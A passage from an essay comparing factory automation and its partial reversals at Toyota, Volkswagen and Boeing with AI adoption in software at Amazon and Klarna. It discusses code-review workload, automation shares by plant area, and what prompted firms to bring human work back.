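By the autumn Amazon was revising how it judges its engineers. Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, announced a guideline that puts the outcome ahead of the choice of tools. According to Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, the guideline values results for customers above how much AI an engineer uses. Amazon was not going back to writing its software by hand, however. Bishop also describes an Amazon team that took a new AI model from idea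 to public release in under a week.

### Doing the work and approving it

Toyota's welders, Boeing's mechanics and Klarna's new recruits did part of the job themselves, whereas a senior engineer who signs off a change sees only what somebody else has produced, perhaps for a few minutes. An approval step may catch a mistake, but it does much less to maintain people's knowledge of the work.

Reviewing also takes time away from the reviewer's other work. Suppose eight engineers each submit two changes a day and a senior colleague spends 20 minutes on each change. The colleague spends five hours and 20 minutes a day reviewing. If AI doubles the number of changes, the reviews would take ten hours and 40 minutes, so the reviewer would have to let a queue build up or read faster. Even a reviewer who did nothing else for eight hours would have only 15 minutes per change.

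Amazon had also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026. Nobody has shown that the cuts caused the outages or left too few reviewers. But careful review needs uninterrupted time, and Roytburg cites an analysis of 164,000 workers who had 9% less of it after they adopted AI tools. Anthropic's paid testers showed that a hurried approval can give very little protection.

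An approval step might not have prevented the one AI-related incident Amazon acknowledges, either. A person was already between the tool and the website and accepted its output. A second engineer who trusted the same wiki would probably have approved the change. Correcting the wiki and limiting how far one mistake can spread would address the causes Amazon named.

An approval step has the advantage of being quick to introduce. A company can start requiring a second signature the same day, whereas Toyota needed years to rebuild its workers' skills.

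### Automation that stayed

None of these firms gave up automation. Kawai's programme was under way at Motomachi while 760 robots took part in 96% of the production process there. Bork puts the automated share of work on Toyota's assembly lines at less than 10%, which seems to contradict this, but the two figures probably cover different parts of carmaking. Jürgens gives these levels of automation around 1990:

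| Part of the plant | Japanese carmakers, 1993 | Volkswagen's Wolfsburg plant, 1991 | Average American plant, 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing body panels | 94% | 95% | Not available |
| Welding the body | 91% | 80% | 94% |
| Painting | 51% | 80% | 59% |
| Final assembly | 10% | 33% | 1.5% |

The Japanese figures are averages of each company's most automated lines, so ordinary lines were probably less automated. Even so, carmakers with very different philosophies had automated the same jobs and left assembly mostly to people. The well-known reversals at Toyota and Tesla both involved assembly. Few people write about a press shop that has run almost without manual work for 30 years, so the published cases make automation look less successful than it has been.

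Some of the failures may also have been due to the machines of the time. In the 1980s, Volkswagen built Hall 54, an assembly hall in Wolfsburg, around long rows of machines designed for fixed tasks. The machines often broke down and couldn't handle the growing number of models and options, and the hall missed its targets for productivity and cost. When Volkswagen abandoned the design in 1997, it replaced those machines with robots, and the automated share of the work rose slightly.

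Better technology didn't remove the limit, though. Automation in Volkswagen's assembly work stayed at around 30% until at least 2012, even though its robots and computers improved greatly. Jürgens's evidence suggests the variety of cars was growing too. AI agents also do best on jobs that stay the same, and a firm that keeps adding exceptions to a job may cancel out the gains from a better model.

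Wages also affect the decision. Toyota's plant in São Bernardo, Brazil, kept many processes manual because that was cheaper. Toyota automated its Tahara plant because workers were scarce, so the need for automation fell when the economy weakened, regardless of how well the machines worked. A company that rehires customer service staff may have found that people cost less than it expected, or that AI cost more.

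Toyota has added automation where it helps. Toyota's *The Functions that Supported Globalization* describes a line at its Takaoka plant, rebuilt by August 2007, where robots help people move heavy parts and cameras and sensors inspect the work. The line could produce a car every 50 seconds. But the assembly hall that Toyota opened at Takaoka in 2018 as a model for the future had only one robot, according to Jürgens.

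Kawai's main argument may also apply less to AI. He told Bork that a factory without workers "would always remain stuck at the same stage of development", because only people can improve a process. Toyota Research Institute's *AI-Empowered Robots Are Learning to Build Cars in Efficiency Push* describes work on robots that learn new skills by themselves, and AI agents can already rewrite the programs they use. Claude helped improve Wu's assistant in this way. But an agent can improve a process only if it can tell that something needs improving, and people had noticed most of the assistant's failures first.

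### What made firms act

The firms discovered their problems in different ways, and the response usually matched whatever had become visible:

| Trigger | Cases | How the firm noticed | What people then did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost output | Boeing's 777, Amazon's website, GM and Tesla | Overtime, unfinished aircraft, shoppers who couldn't pay, missed targets | Fitted fasteners at Boeing; reviewed changes at Amazon |
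| Poor quality | Land Cruiser frames, Klarna | Welds that needed repair, a worse service for customers | Welded by hand until the robots could copy them; answered customers |
| Lost learning | Tahara, Kawai's workspaces, HumanLayer | Fewer suggestions, fading skills, a fault that agents couldn't fix | Made parts by hand; read code again |
| Public or legal pressure | Toyota's recalls, OpenAI after July 2026 | Investigations and news coverage | Toyota put more weight on manual skill; OpenAI's staff went on call for alerts |

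Several cases belong in more than one row. Toyota had a labour shortage, a recession, expensive machines and later the recalls. Because its managers prefer craftsmanship, lost learning is the explanation they would find most attractive to give afterwards. Amazon's outages cost it sales and also drew public attention.

Lost output is the hardest problem to overlook, since a company knows within hours that customers can't buy anything. Poor quality can take longer to notice, especially if staff repair the faults or a satisfaction score stays high. Kawai noticed the loss of skills in about 2003, but the manual workspaces came roughly eight years later. Public pressure depends on outsiders finding out, which usually happens after the harm is done.

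A firm that waits for something to go wrong before bringing people back will therefore tend to act late when its staff are losing knowledge. HumanLayer discovered this loss only because something broke. A software company could check sooner by planting a small fault each month, asking a programmer to repair it without an agent, and recording how long the repair takes. If similar faults took two hours to repair in January and two days in June, the staff would have lost some of their knowledge of the program, even if customers hadn't noticed anything wrong.
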